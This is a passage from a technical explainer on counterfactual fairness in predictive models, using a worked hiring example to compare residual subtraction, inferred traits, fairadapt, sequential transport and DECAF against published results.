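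E(Ŷ | a) = E( E(Y | inputs) | a ) = E( E(Y | inputs, a) | a ) = E(Y | a).

The middle step holds if A is one of the inputs or adds nothing once the inputs are known. The gap in predictions then equals the gap in outcomes.

The paper's music-school example shows why including the protected attribute helps. Men and women have equal musical aptitude and pass the final test at equal rates. A model predicts the final result from an earlier test, which every high-aptitude man passes but 10% of high-aptitude women fail. Without gender as an input, the model gives people who failed the earlier test about a 0.1 chance of passing the final and people who passed it a 0.905 chance. More women than men failed the earlier test, so women's average prediction is 0.04 lower than men's, even though their actual pass rates on the final are equal.

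With gender as an input, the prediction rises to 0.14 for women who failed and drops to 0.05 for men who failed. (The published table gives 0.01 for these men, but the percentages in the example imply 0.05.) The gap between the averages disappears. The prediction for women who passed falls slightly, from 0.905 to 0.903, because the earlier test is less accurate for women.

The result has two limits. If a school accepts everyone whose prediction is above 0.5, it is back to the pass-or-fail case, and the gap can return. Also, matching the gap in outcomes is only desirable if the outcomes are fair. In the hiring model, supplying religion raises its effect from 0.6 to 1 and its association from 1.2 to 1.5. An employer who believes that religion's influence on experience reflects past discrimination would be reproducing all of it.

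Supplying the attribute may also be illegal. Sharma, who works at the online lender Upstart, explains that American lenders face claims of disparate treatment if they use protected attributes or proxies for them in decisions. They therefore build models without the attributes and typically delete features they identify as proxies, which makes the models less accurate. In insurance, Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022) note in *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* that bans on pricing by protected characteristics lead to proxy discrimination. A ban on using A can therefore lead models to substitute proxies, which may also be prohibited.

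One compromise is to train a model with A as an input, then replace everyone's A with the average when making predictions. Edström and colleagues tested such a method, based on work by Lindholm and colleagues. In the hiring model, training gives A + Z, and replacing A with its average of 0 leaves Z, which is version (a). The proxies don't pick up A's effect, because A was itself an input during training.

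This worked well in the linear simulation but poorly in one where the outcome was the product A × Z × W plus noise. A also averaged 0 there, so the ideal formula would predict 0 for everyone.

Sharma's own method also uses the attribute only in training. It adjusts a proxy feature, using the applicant's other features, until no range of the proxy's values strongly indicates one group. A simple version would cap the recorded length of an applicant's credit history, which otherwise reveals age. The method targets single features, so a combination of features could still act as a proxy. On whether the law should permit training on the attribute, Tschantz mentions the view that this may be acceptable even where using the attribute to classify people is not, but does not pursue it.

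### Is association without a causal path unfair?

Versions (a) and (b) contain no causal path from religion to the prediction, yet applicants with a higher A get higher predictions on average. Both are counterfactually fair by the lemma of Kusner and colleagues. Lindholm and colleagues also distinguish proxy discrimination from a gap between groups. They present a pricing model that they consider unproblematic for insurance because it is free of proxy discrimination, even though it fails standard group fairness criteria.

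Tschantz gives an example that supports this side. The result of a genetic test for the sickle-cell allele is associated with race, and doctors could use it to predict sickle-cell anaemia. It would be odd to call the result a proxy for race, because the result and the disease are much more closely related to each other than either is to race.

He also gives an example that supports the other side. An employer who wants to avoid workers with high healthcare costs could favour applicants who are willing to gather shopping carts. Good health causes both the willingness and the low costs, and neither causes the other. Willingness is still serving as a proxy, so a definition that counts only descendants of the protected attribute as proxies is too narrow.

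American disparate impact law doesn't require a causal path either. The causal framework in *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* reflects this by counting influence through a common cause as discriminatory unless that cause is listed as a business necessity. Plečko and Bareinboim add that when there are several common causes, an analyst may have to separate their contributions, because business necessity could excuse one and not another.

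The two sides mostly argue about whether any association is acceptable, but version (a) is easier to defend than version (b). In version (a), exam results have a weight of 1, which is what they contribute to real experience. In version (b) the weight is 1.5, and the extra 0.5 is there only because exam results predict religion. Tschantz describes a definition by the legal scholars Prince and Schwarcz, who count a practice as proxy discrimination if its usefulness comes at least partly from its link to the protected group. Under this definition only version (b) discriminates, although counterfactual fairness accepts both. Comparing the weights with and without religion in the regression also distinguishes the two versions, since adding religion lowers the weight on exam results in (b) from 1.5 to 1.

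Under the prediction 1.5Z, an applicant who scores one point lower on the exam loses 1.5 points of predicted performance. Only 1 of those points reflects the lower score itself. The other half point is a penalty applied because lower scorers have a lower average A, whatever the applicant's own religion. The prediction therefore uses exam results to guess religion. The employer can defend 1.5Z as the more accurate prediction at every exam score, and as treating applicants with the same score alike, but an employer who may not ask about religion needs a separate argument for being allowed to guess it.

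Critics who also reject version (a) can ask for family background to be protected too. Silva regards that choice as a value judgement. Here, it would leave no recorded variable that satisfies the lemma, because exam results, neighbourhood and experience are all affected by family background. The employer would have to predict from something it had inferred.

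## Residuals and inferred traits that are computed from the attribute

An employer that knows applicants' religion can subtract religion's estimated contribution from another record and keep the remainder, known as a residual. It can also use religion and the other records together to infer a hidden trait, such as ability, that it assumes religion does not affect. In both cases, religion is an input to the code and so a parent of the generated variable, but it may still have no overall effect on that variable.

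### Subtracting the attribute's contribution

Suppose the employer now collects full work histories, so it has each applicant's real experience, W. In the hiring model, each unit of religion adds one unit of experience directly. Version (d) subtracts it:

Ŵ = W − A.

Religion affects this estimate through two paths. The path through real experience, A → W → Ŵ, contributes +1, and the direct path, A → Ŵ, contributes −1, so the total effect of religion is 0. The applicant with A = 1 and W = 4 gets an estimate of 3. If A were 0, W would be 3 and the estimate would still be 3.

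The remainder, W − A, equals Z + e4, so family background still links it to religion, and their association is 0.5, as in version (a). Version (d) accounts for 63% of the variance in performance, compared with 50% for version (a), because it keeps e4, the applicant's own extra experience, which version (a) discards.

The employer has to know that 1 is the right amount to subtract. The obvious way to find out is to regress experience on religion, but the slope of that regression is the association, 1.5, and not the effect. Using this slope gives version (e):

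Ŵ = W − 1.5A.

A regression's residuals are uncorrelated with its inputs, so the association is now 0. But religion adds only 1 to experience, so subtracting 1.5 overcorrects and leaves an effect of −0.5. The same applicant gets 2.5, and would get 3 if A were 0.

| Version | Formula | Effect of A | Association with A | Variance in performance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (d) | W − A | 0 | 0.5 | 63% |
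| (e) | W − 1.5A | −0.5 | 0 | 31% |

The employer can find the right coefficient by regressing experience on both religion and exam results, which gives 1 for each. This works because family background affects experience only through exam results. If the employer left out exam results, the regression would give 1.5 for religion, and the employer couldn't tell from the output that this was wrong.

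A later model can also undo the cancellation. If the employer trains a final model on version (d) and neighbourhood, the model learns Ŷ = 1.125Ŵ + 0.625V, and religion has an effect of 0.625. If the final model receives religion itself, it learns Ŷ = Ŵ + A, which equals W.

### Three levels of modelling

Kusner and colleagues describe three ways to build a counterfactually fair predictor, each with stronger assumptions than the last:

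- Level 1 uses only recorded variables that A does not affect. The designer needs to know which variables are descendants of A, but nothing else about the causal model.
- Level 2 assumes hidden traits that partly cause the recorded variables, and infers them from the whole record, including A.
- Level 3 assumes that each recorded variable is a fixed function of its parents plus an error. The designer calculates each person's errors and uses them as inputs.

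Version (a) is a Level 1 predictor because it uses only exam results. Version (d) is a Level 3 predictor because it relies on recovering e4 exactly.

Kusner and colleagues tried the approach on a survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools. The task was to predict first-year grades from race, sex, earlier college grades and scores on the LSAT, the law school admission test. They believed that race and sex affected both college grades and LSAT scores, so Level 1 had no observed features it could use. For Level 2 they assumed that a trait called knowledge, which is independent of race and sex, influences college grades, LSAT scores and first-year grades. For Level 3 they regressed college grades and LSAT scores on race and sex and kept the residuals. They trained each model on 80% of the students and tested it on the rest.

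| Model | Inputs to the final prediction | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Full | college grades, LSAT, race, sex | 0.873 |
| Unaware | college grades, LSAT | 0.894 |
| Level 2 | inferred knowledge | 0.929 |
| Level 3 | residuals of college grades and LSAT | 0.918 |

Fairness seems to reduce accuracy only slightly here because there was little accuracy to lose. As Silva points out, the signal in this dataset is weak compared with the noise.

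Kusner and colleagues tested whether the full and unaware models were fair by treating the fitted Level 2 model as the truth. They simulated students from it, changed the students' race or sex, and compared the predictions. Changing race shifted both models' predictions, though the unaware model's shifted less. Changing sex made little difference, because sex had almost no influence on grades or LSAT scores in the fitted model.

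This check cannot show whether the Level 2 model is right. Kusner and colleagues reply that researchers normally test causal methods on simulations that satisfy the methods' assumptions. That is a reasonable defence of the algorithm, but it does not show whether the law-school predictions were fair to real students. The Level 3 residuals are also computed like version (e), by regressing on the protected attributes alone. If race shares causes with test scores, the subtraction removes the wrong amount.

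The name given to an inferred trait can also be misleading. In a second example, Kusner and colleagues modelled 38,609 police stops of men in New York in 2014. They inferred a trait called "criminality" from arrests, searches, frisks, use of force and weapons found, with race as a separate cause of all of these. They say the model has no solid theoretical basis and is only an illustration. Anything other than race that made officers more aggressive, such as a stop in a heavily policed area, could raise a man's inferred criminality.

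### A trait and its estimate

Religion does not affect family background in the hiring model, so a prediction from family background itself would be counterfactually fair. But the employer has only an estimate of it. Religion and exam results each equal family background plus an error of the same size, so the best estimate from the application form is

Û = (A + Z)/3.

Changing A does not change Z, so no indirect effect through Z offsets the direct effect, and the effect of religion on the estimate is 1/3. The applicant with A = 1 and Z = 2 gets an estimate of 1. If A were 0, the estimate would be 0.67, although the applicant's real family background would be the same.

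Kusner and colleagues treat an inferred trait as if it had been measured, and hold it fixed when A changes. They acknowledge that the inference will usually depend on A, but in their view this dependence reflects a comparison between different people who happen to have the same record, while counterfactual fairness concerns a single person. That is reasonable for the trait itself, but the employer's decision uses the estimate, and changing A and rerunning the whole pipeline would show the effect of 1/3.

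The routes do cancel if the trait is independent of A and the system can recover it exactly, as in the red-car example. *Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* assumes both conditions and describes them as common in this literature. Family background is not independent of A, and the system cannot recover it exactly.

### Correcting the descendants of the attribute

Chiappa uses the same kind of subtraction to remove only the forbidden influences. In her main example, A affects M, L and Y, M affects L and Y, and L affects Y. The links A → M and A → Y are forbidden, while A → L is permitted. For each person, the method takes four steps:

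1. Calculate the errors in M and L from the person's record.
2. Recompute M with A set to a baseline value, keeping the person's error.
3. Recompute L from the corrected M and the person's real A, again keeping the error.
4. Predict Y from the corrected M and L, with A at its baseline in the equation for Y.

Suppose the baseline is 0, each unit of A adds 2 to M, and each unit of M adds 3 to L. For a person with A = 1, the method subtracts 2 from M and 6 from L. The prediction still uses the rest of their record. An earlier method by Nabi and Shpitser averages over M and L instead, so its prediction doesn't reflect how this person differs from others with the same A and background. In the hiring model, forbidding only the link A → W and using a baseline of 0 turns W into W − A, which is version (d).

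Chiappa warns that the correction will probably fail if the model's equations are wrong. The calculated error contains everything the equation leaves out. If the real equation for M includes an interaction between A and another variable but the model's equation does not, the interaction ends up in the error, and step 2 carries it into the supposedly corrected value.

Her remedy adds a hidden variable to the equation for each corrected descendant, and penalises the model during training if that variable's distribution differs between groups. She tested this on the Adult dataset, which contains 48,842 census records for predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000. In this test, sex was forbidden from influencing the prediction directly or through marital status.

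| Training steps | Difference between the sexes in the hidden variable for marital status | Accuracy of fair predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 (no penalty yet) | 611 | 81.7% |
| 8,000 | 6.7 | 80.2% |
| 15,000 | 3.0 | 79.4% |
| 20,000 | 3.2 | 74.0% |

The first row shows how much information about sex the hidden variable contained. The penalty removed most of it and reduced accuracy only modestly, but with further training the accuracy fell to that of a dummy classifier. Nabi and Shpitser's method reached 72% on the same task. Chiappa also altered the Berkeley admissions data to add direct discrimination against women. Her method's accuracy was 67.1%, close to the 67.9% achievable with the permitted path alone. Using the forbidden path as well gave 71.6%.

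Kusner and colleagues object to such penalties, arguing that making an inferred trait look independent of A is neither necessary nor sufficient for counterfactual fairness. The hiring model supports their argument when exam results are missing, because the hidden part of experience is then Z + e4, which really is associated with religion through family background. A penalty that forced this association to zero would turn version (d) into version (e). Chiappa's penalty is safer where A shares no causes with the variables being corrected, as in her main example.

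### Is counterfactual fairness just statistical parity?

Version (e) illustrates Silva's dispute with Rosenblatt and Witter. All the variables in the hiring model are normally distributed, so zero association means that the estimate has the same distribution at every level of religion, which satisfies statistical parity. But the estimate is not counterfactually fair, because religion has an effect of −0.5 on it.

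It would nevertheless count as fair under Rosenblatt and Witter's proof. They take any predictor that satisfies statistical parity, declare its output to be a hidden trait that A does not affect, and let the new predictor return that trait unchanged. A therefore does not affect the prediction. In the hiring model, this means defining T = W − 1.5A and rewriting the equation for experience as W = T + 1.5A, which fits the data perfectly.

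Silva replies that the proof wrongly treats a mathematical construct as a causal variable. The equation W = T + 1.5A is always true as arithmetic, but as a structural equation it implies that raising religion by one unit would raise experience by 1.5 units. In the hiring model, experience would rise by only 1 unit.

The employer's data cannot show which equation is right. Imagine a second world in which family background plays no part and religion itself affects exam results: Z = 0.5A + an independent error with variance 1.5. If A still has a variance of 2 and the other equations stay the same, every recorded variable has exactly the same joint distribution as before. But the two versions swap places:

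| Version | Association with A in both worlds | Effect of A if family background affects religion and exam results | Effect of A if religion affects exam results |
|---|---|---|---|
| (d) W − A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| (e) W − 1.5A | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |

An experiment that changed people's religion could distinguish these two worlds, if anyone could run it. Silva's counterexample, in which the score is standardised within each group, is a harder problem because even a perfect experiment would not resolve it.

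Let A be 0 or 1 and as good as randomly assigned. A person's score would be X₀ with A = 0 and X₁ with A = 1. These potential scores are jointly normal with means μ₀ and μ₁, standard deviations σ₀ and σ₁, and correlation ρ. The prediction is the standardised score:

Ŷ = (X − μ_A)/σ_A.

If someone with A = 0 has prediction z, then given their actual score, X₁ has mean μ₁ + ρσ₁z and standard deviation σ₁√(1 − ρ²). With A = 1, their prediction would therefore be normally distributed with mean ρz and standard deviation √(1 − ρ²). For z = 2 and ρ = 0.5, this counterfactual prediction has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.87. When z = 2, the actual and counterfactual predictions are certain to match only if ρ = 1.

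An experiment can reveal both means and both standard deviations, but not ρ. The usual additive equation assumes that a person's error is the same whatever their A, which fixes ρ at 1 and hides this problem. Version (d) depends on the same assumption. If e4 took a new value at each level of religion, the average effect of religion on version (d) would still be 0, but individual applicants' estimates would change.

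Rosenblatt and Witter partly anticipate the objection. They cite earlier work showing that statistical parity does not guarantee counterfactual fairness once the causal model is fixed, and say they consider the case where they can choose the model. Their theorem therefore shows that a designer who may choose the causal model can describe any predictor that satisfies statistical parity as counterfactually fair. It does not establish whether a prediction is fair in the real world.

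Their other theorem, that counterfactual fairness implies statistical parity, requires hidden traits that are independent of A. Silva accepts the implication in that special case, and Kusner and colleagues noted a version of it in 2017. The independence assumption also provides a check. If a model assumes that its errors are independent of A but the calculated errors differ between groups, something in the model is wrong.

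Rosenblatt and Witter ran this check on the law-school data, dividing students into four groups by race and sex. The knowledge trait from Level 2 passed, with a p-value of 0.95. The Level 3 residuals failed, with p-values of 0.013 for college grades and about 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ for the LSAT. They may have failed because subtraction moves a group's scores up or down without changing the shape of their distribution. Rosenblatt and Witter present this as a case where a supposedly counterfactually fair algorithm violates statistical parity. Silva answers that such results mean little if the causal model is wrong, and the failed check is evidence that this model was wrong.

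Rosenblatt and Witter also report that two simple methods, which adjust predictions to have the same distribution in every group, beat all three levels on fairness, accuracy and efficiency. In their law-school results, however, the simple methods had errors of 0.919 and 0.921, lower than Level 2's 0.936 but higher than Level 3's 0.908.

### When the causal model is wrong

Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, argue that most causal models in this field are wrong because the people in a dataset have been selected. The usual models assume independent errors and a protected attribute that shares no causes with the other variables. For law school, this implies that if the men who applied had been born female, they would have looked just like the women who applied. But some of those men might never have applied, because society may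 discourage women from careers in law.

Fawkes and colleagues derive a condition that data must meet for the usual models to be correct, and the Adult dataset fails it. Women in the general population were 0.475 times as likely as men to be in the dataset, which included every woman in the census who met its criteria, such as positive working hours. If the usual models were correct, such a woman's probability of inclusion had she been born male would be 1/0.475, or about 2.1, which is impossible because no probability can exceed 1. The usual models therefore can't give correct counterfactuals for sex on this dataset, which undermines Chiappa's experiment on it. The argument assumes that sex at birth is close to random in the general population. Fawkes and colleagues do not extend it to race, because a child's race is correlated with family education, wealth and neighbourhood from birth.

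They also prove that a predictor that is counterfactually fair under one of the usual models satisfies statistical parity on the data that the model fits. They argue that if the model is wrong, the designer gets only statistical parity. Version (e) is an example, because its association with religion is zero whichever world is real, but religion's effect on it is not always zero.

Fawkes and colleagues worry about an applicant whose disability halves the time they can study, but who still does well enough to apply. The usual models would treat this person as an average applicant without the disability, although they are probably exceptional. Silva replies that a fair predictor can reward both the person's actual score and the higher score they would have had without the disability. Someone with the disability would then rank at least as high as someone without it with the same actual score.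 This works if the designer knows the higher score, but a model fitted only to applicants may not provide it, because the disabled people who would have scored lower never applied.

One response to this uncertainty is to limit unfairness under several causal models at once, as Kusner and colleagues do in separate work. In the hiring model, the employer could subtract 1.25A, which would make religion's effect −0.25 in one world and 0.25 in the other. A stricter choice is W − A − Z, which equals e4. Religion has no effect on it in either world, but it explains only an eighth of the variance in performance.

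### Learned counterfactuals

Newer methods often use neural networks to generate counterfactual records, but they still need causal assumptions. *FairPFN* (2025) notes that counterfactuals traditionally require full knowledge of the causal model. *Toward Individual Fairness Without Centralized Data* (2026) notes that many methods in this area assume a trusted causal structure or access to every feature.

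*Learning Counterfactually Fair Models via Improved Generation with Neural Causal Models* (Kher et al., 2025) focuses on mistakes in inferring the hidden terms. Kher and colleagues train one network to generate a person's features from A and hidden noise, and another to infer the noise from the person's record. An extra training term requires that the counterfactual records generated for a value of A, taken over the whole population, match the real records of people with that value.

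This rules out some bad models, but it cannot determine ρ in Silva's example, because every value of ρ gives the same population distribution. For such cases, Kher and colleagues add an optional preference for counterfactual records close to the real ones. In Silva's example, this preference would select ρ = 1, which is a reasonable default, but no data support that value over others.

Kher and colleagues' second contribution is a fairness penalty that compares whole distributions of predictions. Earlier penalties compared averages, but two distributions can have the same average and different spreads. They tested the penalty on a synthetic insurance dataset of 5,000 people and on real crime data with 1,794 training records and 200 test records. They report a better trade-off between accuracy and fairness than with an earlier penalty. However, they used their own generator with both penalties,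 so the comparison doesn't show whether their counterfactuals are more accurate than earlier ones.

*Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* deals with systems that output a set of plausible outcomes instead of a single prediction. The method scores how poorly each possible outcome fits the person under every value of A, then combines the scores, for example by averaging. It keeps the outcomes whose combined score is below a threshold. Every counterfactual version of the same person produces the same scores, so they all get the same set. In tests on synthetic and real data, the method greatly reduced unfairness and made the sets only modestly larger.

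The set contains the true outcome at a chosen rate, such as 90%, as long as new cases resemble the earlier ones. This holds for any scoring rule, even if the causal model is wrong. The fairness guarantee, however, requires correct counterfactual records, so a system could achieve the chosen rate exactly and still treat people differently because of A.

*Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (2026) addresses cases where the causal diagram is in doubt. It describes two measures of unfairness: the share of people with a negative prediction who would get a positive one if A were different, and the share of people with a positive prediction who would get a negative one. Both depend on the diagram used to generate the counterfactuals. For an employer who accepts everyone whose version (e) estimate is above a cut-off, both shares would be zero if religion affects exam results. If family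 background instead explains the link between religion and exam results, making applicants less religious would turn some rejections into acceptances.

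## Replacing a variable and recomputing everything that depends on it

When a pipeline replaces a variable with a generated version, it must also use the replacement to regenerate any other variables it uses that depend on the original. Their recorded values still reflect the original, including the influence that the designer wanted to remove. Chiappa's method, for example, recomputes L from the corrected M.

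### An interview score

Suppose the employer also interviews applicants, and interviewers respond to experience. The interview score is Q = W + e6, and performance now depends on both experience and whatever the interview measures:

Y = W + Q + e7.

The new errors are independent standard normal variables. Religion adds one unit to experience and, through experience, one unit to the interview score, so the effect of A on Y is 2.

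The employer replaces experience with Ŵ = Z, as in version (a), but keeps the recorded interview score, so Ŷ = Ŵ + Q. Religion has no effect on Ŵ, but it still affects Q, because the applicant's real experience influenced the interview score. The path A → W → Q → Ŷ is therefore open, and the product of its coefficients is 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. Suppose the applicant with A = 1, Z = 2 and W = 4 scores 5 in the interview. The prediction is 2 + 5 = 7. If A were 0, W would be 3, Q would be 4 and the prediction would be 2 + 4 = 6.

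To close the path, the employer has to generate the interview score from estimated experience. With Q̂ = Ŵ, the prediction is 2Z, which is 4 for this applicant whatever their religion.

| Interview score used | Prediction | Effect of A | Association with A | Variance in performance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | Z + Q | 1 | 2 | 87% |
| Regenerated as an average | 2Z | 0 | 1 | 53% |
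| Regenerated, keeping the applicant's own error | 2Z + e6 | 0 | 1 | 57% |

Accuracy falls a lot because the recorded score contains much of the information about real experience that Ŵ leaves out. The last row recovers a little accuracy by adding back how much better or worse the applicant interviewed than expected from their experience. The employer needs to know real experience to calculate this difference, since e6 = Q − W.

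Retraining makes the failure worse. If the employer fits a new final formula to Ŵ and the recorded Q, their weights become 0.43 and 1.71. The effect of religion is then 1.71, most of the original 2, because the interview score is a good substitute for the experience the employer removed.

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Procedural Fairness Through Decoupling Objectionable Data Generating Components*, turn the principle into a procedure. They first fit every equation in the causal diagram without any fairness constraint. Then, working from causes to effects, they choose a value for each input to each equation:

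1. If the arrow from that input is objectionable, use a fixed reference value.
2. Otherwise, if an ancestor of the input has been set to a reference value, use the value recomputed from it.
3. Otherwise, use the recorded value.

If the arrow from religion to experience is objectionable and the reference value is 0, step 1 gives Ŵ = Z, step 2 gives Q̂ = Ŵ, and step 3 leaves exam results unchanged.

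Tang and colleagues choose the reference values that give the least advantaged group the best predictions. These values are not always the obvious ones. On the Adult income data, when the arrows from sex and marital status to income were marked as objectionable, the best choice for women was to treat everyone as female and married.

### fairadapt: keeping each person's rank

fairadapt is a program that rewrites a dataset to show what each person's record would have been under one value of the protected attribute. Plečko and Meinshausen (2019), in *Fair Data Adaptation with Quantile Preservation*, introduced the method, which researchers have since also built into a language-model system. Its inputs are the data, a causal diagram, a baseline value of A and a list of any variables to leave unchanged. Its output is an adapted dataset, made as follows:

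1. Set A to the baseline for everyone.
2. Take the descendants of A in causal order, so that parents come before children.
3. For each variable, find the person's rank among people with the same A and the same values of the variable's other parents.
4. Give the person the value that has the same rank among people with the baseline A and the already adapted values of those parents.

The example applicant has A = 1, Z = 2, experience of 4 and an interview score of 5. Among people with A = 1 and Z = 2, average experience is 3 with a standard deviation of 1, so the applicant is at about the 84th percentile. The same percentile among people with A = 0 and Z = 2 is 3, which becomes the applicant's adapted experience. The interview score is also at the 84th percentile among people with experience of 4, and that percentile among people with experience of 3 is a score of 4. The prediction therefore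 falls from 4 + 5 = 9 to 3 + 4 = 7, which is what the applicant would have got if A had been 0. Adapting experience but not the interview score would have given 3 + 5 = 8.

Plečko and Meinshausen show the same chain of corrections in real records from the COMPAS reoffending data. They adapted the data with white people as the baseline and printed the records of five non-white men aged 30.

| Juvenile felonies, recorded | Juvenile felonies, adapted | Prior offences, recorded | Prior offences, adapted |
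|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| 0 | 0 | 8 | 5 |
| 0 | 0 | 17 | 13 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 | 11 |
| 1 | 0 | 15 | 9 |

The man with 20 prior offences ends up with fewer than the man with 17. This is probably because the method first reduced the first man's juvenile felonies from 2 to 0 and then recomputed his prior offences from the cleaner juvenile record.

The central assumption is that people would keep their rank if A changed, which amounts to setting ρ to 1 in Silva's example. Plečko and Meinshausen accept that no experiment could test this assumption, but argue that an adjustment based on it changes the data as little as possible, keeps people in the same order, and leaves records unchanged when the groups do not differ.

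Part of the guarantee holds even if the assumption is false, provided the diagram is right. Individual predictions may be wrong, but the distribution of predictions is still the same whatever value an intervention gives to A. This amounts to statistical parity if A has no causes in the diagram and no variables are exempt from adaptation.

Categorical variables cause a further difficulty, because many people share the same value and so have no exact rank. Suppose 50% of the baseline group and 40% of the other group have a qualification. To make the shares equal, fairadapt randomly picks one in six of the unqualified people in the other group and records them as qualified. Two people with identical records can then get different predictions. Only the non-baseline group is subject to this random change, but Plečko and Meinshausen suggest averaging predictions over both possible baselines to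 spread the effect across both groups.

The outcome is also a descendant of A, so training on recorded outcomes can break the recomputation rule. In one of Plečko and Meinshausen's examples, A affects two features, X and R, but only X affects the outcome. The designer adapts X and leaves R alone because its dependence on A is acceptable. If the designer trains on the recorded outcomes, they still contain the gap that A caused through X. R helps predict that gap, so the model gives R weight even though R has no effect on the outcome. Plečko and Meinshausen recommend training either on entirely original data or on entirely adapted data, including outcomes, and using adapted records for prediction in both cases.

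The user must therefore know A for every new applicant, which can be a legal problem. The original method also assumed that nothing in the diagram causes A and that the errors are independent. A later version of the software, described in *fairadapt* (Plečko, Bennett and Meinshausen, 2024), relaxes both assumptions but still accepts only two values of A, so it could not handle the continuous religion score in the hiring model unless the user first divided applicants into two groups.

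### Sequential transport

Optimal transport turns one distribution into another with the least total movement. For a single continuous variable, this means matching ranks, so the person at the 84th percentile of one group moves to the 84th percentile of the other. *Sequential Conditional Transport on Probabilistic Graphs for Interpretable Counterfactual Fairness* (Fernandes Machado, Charpentier and Gallic, 2025) applies this to one variable at a time, in causal order. It follows the same principle as fairadapt but uses a different estimation method.

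The inputs are a dataset, a causal diagram and the record of one person from group 0. The output is that person's counterfactual record in group 1.

1. Sort the variables so that parents come before children.
2. In group 0, estimate the variable's distribution among people whose parent values are close to the person's own, and find the person's rank.
3. In group 1, estimate the distribution among people whose parent values are close to the person's *transported* values, and take the value at the same rank.
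4. Repeat for the next variable, then give the finished record to the model under test.

The method assumes that the diagram is known, that nothing in it causes the protected attribute, and that variables are continuous. For a categorical variable, it instead estimates the probability of each category from the transported parents and draws a category at random according to those probabilities. Fernandes Machado and colleagues use the method to measure unfairness and leave its use in repairing models to future work.

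They tested it on the law-school data that Kusner and colleagues had used, but assumed that college grades also affect LSAT scores. Two models, one using race and one not, predicted whether a student's first-year grade would be above the median. The table gives the average change in the predicted probability for 1,282 Black students when their records are replaced with counterfactual records in which they are white.

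| How the counterfactual record was made | Model with race | Model without race |
|---|---|---|
| Change race only | 0.22 | 0 |
| fairadapt | 0.381 | 0.192 |
| Optimal transport of the whole record, ignoring the diagram | 0.373 | 0.182 |
| Sequential transport | 0.372 | 0.182 |

The first row shows the common audit, which changes only race, so any model that leaves race out will pass. When grades and test scores change along with race, the model without race shows a difference of 18 or 19 percentage points.

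The two methods' results differ more on data with more variables, some of them categorical. For models that use the protected attribute, the average change on the Adult data was 0.24 with fairadapt and 0.29 with sequential transport. On COMPAS it was −0.02 and +0.02, so being white would have lowered the predicted risk according to fairadapt and raised it according to sequential transport. Both methods used the same diagrams and idea of preserving ranks, so the differences must come from estimation and from how they handle categories. The close match on the law-school data, which has only two features to transport, is therefore weak evidence that the results will match on other data.

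### DECAF: cutting arrows in a data generator

A hospital or statistical agency may publish synthetic records in place of real ones, and it can try to remove unfair influences as it generates them. For this purpose, *DECAF* (van Breugel, Kyono and colleagues, 2021) presents a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one neural network learns to produce records that a second cannot distinguish from real ones.

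The method takes real data, a causal diagram and a choice of fairness definition, and produces a synthetic dataset that other people can use to train ordinary models.

1. Train a separate generator for each column, which sees only that column's parents and some random noise.
2. List the arrows that the fairness definition requires cutting.
3. Generate the columns in causal order. Where an arrow is cut, give the child a substitute for the parent's value, such as one drawn at random from the parent's overall distribution.
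4. Give every later column the values that have already been generated.

Step 4 applies the recomputation rule when generating the synthetic data. The parent's column keeps its generated value, and the substitute replaces that value only along the cut arrow. Because the arrows are cut after training, one trained generator can produce datasets for several fairness definitions.

However, models trained on the synthetic data will be used on real people, whose records nobody has recomputed. Suppose the employer cuts the arrow from religion to experience. In the synthetic data, religion no longer affects experience, interview scores or performance. But performance still equals experience plus interview score plus an error, so a model trained on the data learns Ŷ = W + Q. When it assesses real applicants, religion has its full effect of 2 on the prediction.

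van Breugel and colleagues therefore define fairness by how the best model trained on synthetic data behaves on real data. This is why DECAF mainly cuts arrows next to the outcome instead of those next to the protected attribute. It offers three main definitions, one of which, conditional fairness, is different from counterfactual fairness.

| Definition | Arrows to cut | Cuts in the hiring model |
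|---|---|---|
| Fairness through unawareness | Any arrow between A and Y. If A and Y both affect some third variable, also one of the two arrows into it | None |
| Conditional fairness | Arrows between Y and any variable still associated with A when chosen explanatory variables are held fixed | None if experience is explanatory, or both W → Y and Q → Y if only exam results are |
| Demographic parity | Arrows between Y and any variable associated with A | W → Y and Q → Y |

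Unawareness requires the extra cut because A can help predict an outcome when both affect a third variable. For example, if religion and performance both affected promotion, an applicant's religion would help predict their performance once their promotion was known.

Cutting only the direct arrow from A to Y leaves every indirect route open. The hiring model has no direct arrow, so unawareness requires no cuts and the effect stays at 2. Demographic parity requires closing every route, but here that leaves performance with no inputs, so the best model predicts the same value for everyone. If exam results affected performance directly, demographic parity would also require cutting that arrow, because family background links exam results to religion. DECAF can also apply definitions that count only directed paths from A, which would leave that arrow in place.

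The main experiment used the Adult data, with sex as the protected attribute. The unawareness version cut the arrow from sex to income. The conditional version also cut the arrows to income from marital status and relationship, and the demographic parity version cut all of these plus the arrows from education, occupation, type of employer and working hours. In each of 10 repetitions, van Breugel and colleagues trained a classifier on the synthetic data and tested it on data from real people. The area under the curve (AUC) in the table is the probability that the classifier ranks a random high earner above a random low earner, so 0.5 is chance.

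| Synthetic data | AUC | Change when only sex is switched | Gap between men and women |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cuts | 0.781 | 0.152 | 0.198 |
| Unawareness | 0.765 | 0.004 | 0.054 |
| Conditional fairness | 0.769 | 0.003 | 0.039 |
| Demographic parity | 0.672 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

The unawareness cut nearly eliminates the direct influence of sex, but a gap of about 5 percentage points remains. Removing the sex column before training DECAF gave a gap of 4.4 points, so on this dataset, cutting the direct arrow was no better than leaving sex out.

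DECAF did much better on a small credit dataset, to which van Breugel and colleagues had added discrimination by denying credit to some members of one ethnic group. When they removed ethnicity and used another kind of GAN, the gap in predictions was still 0.41. DECAF reduced it to 0.10 with the unawareness cut and 0.01 with the demographic parity cut. DECAF uses ethnicity during training, so the other columns do not take over ethnicity's effect.

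The result also depends on the substitute values. Drawing ethnicity at random treats some people from every group as members of the group that faces discrimination, so the added credit denials fall on people at random instead of disappearing. Giving everyone the advantaged group's value removes these denials, and it produced better data in a further test.

### Edge cutting with other generators

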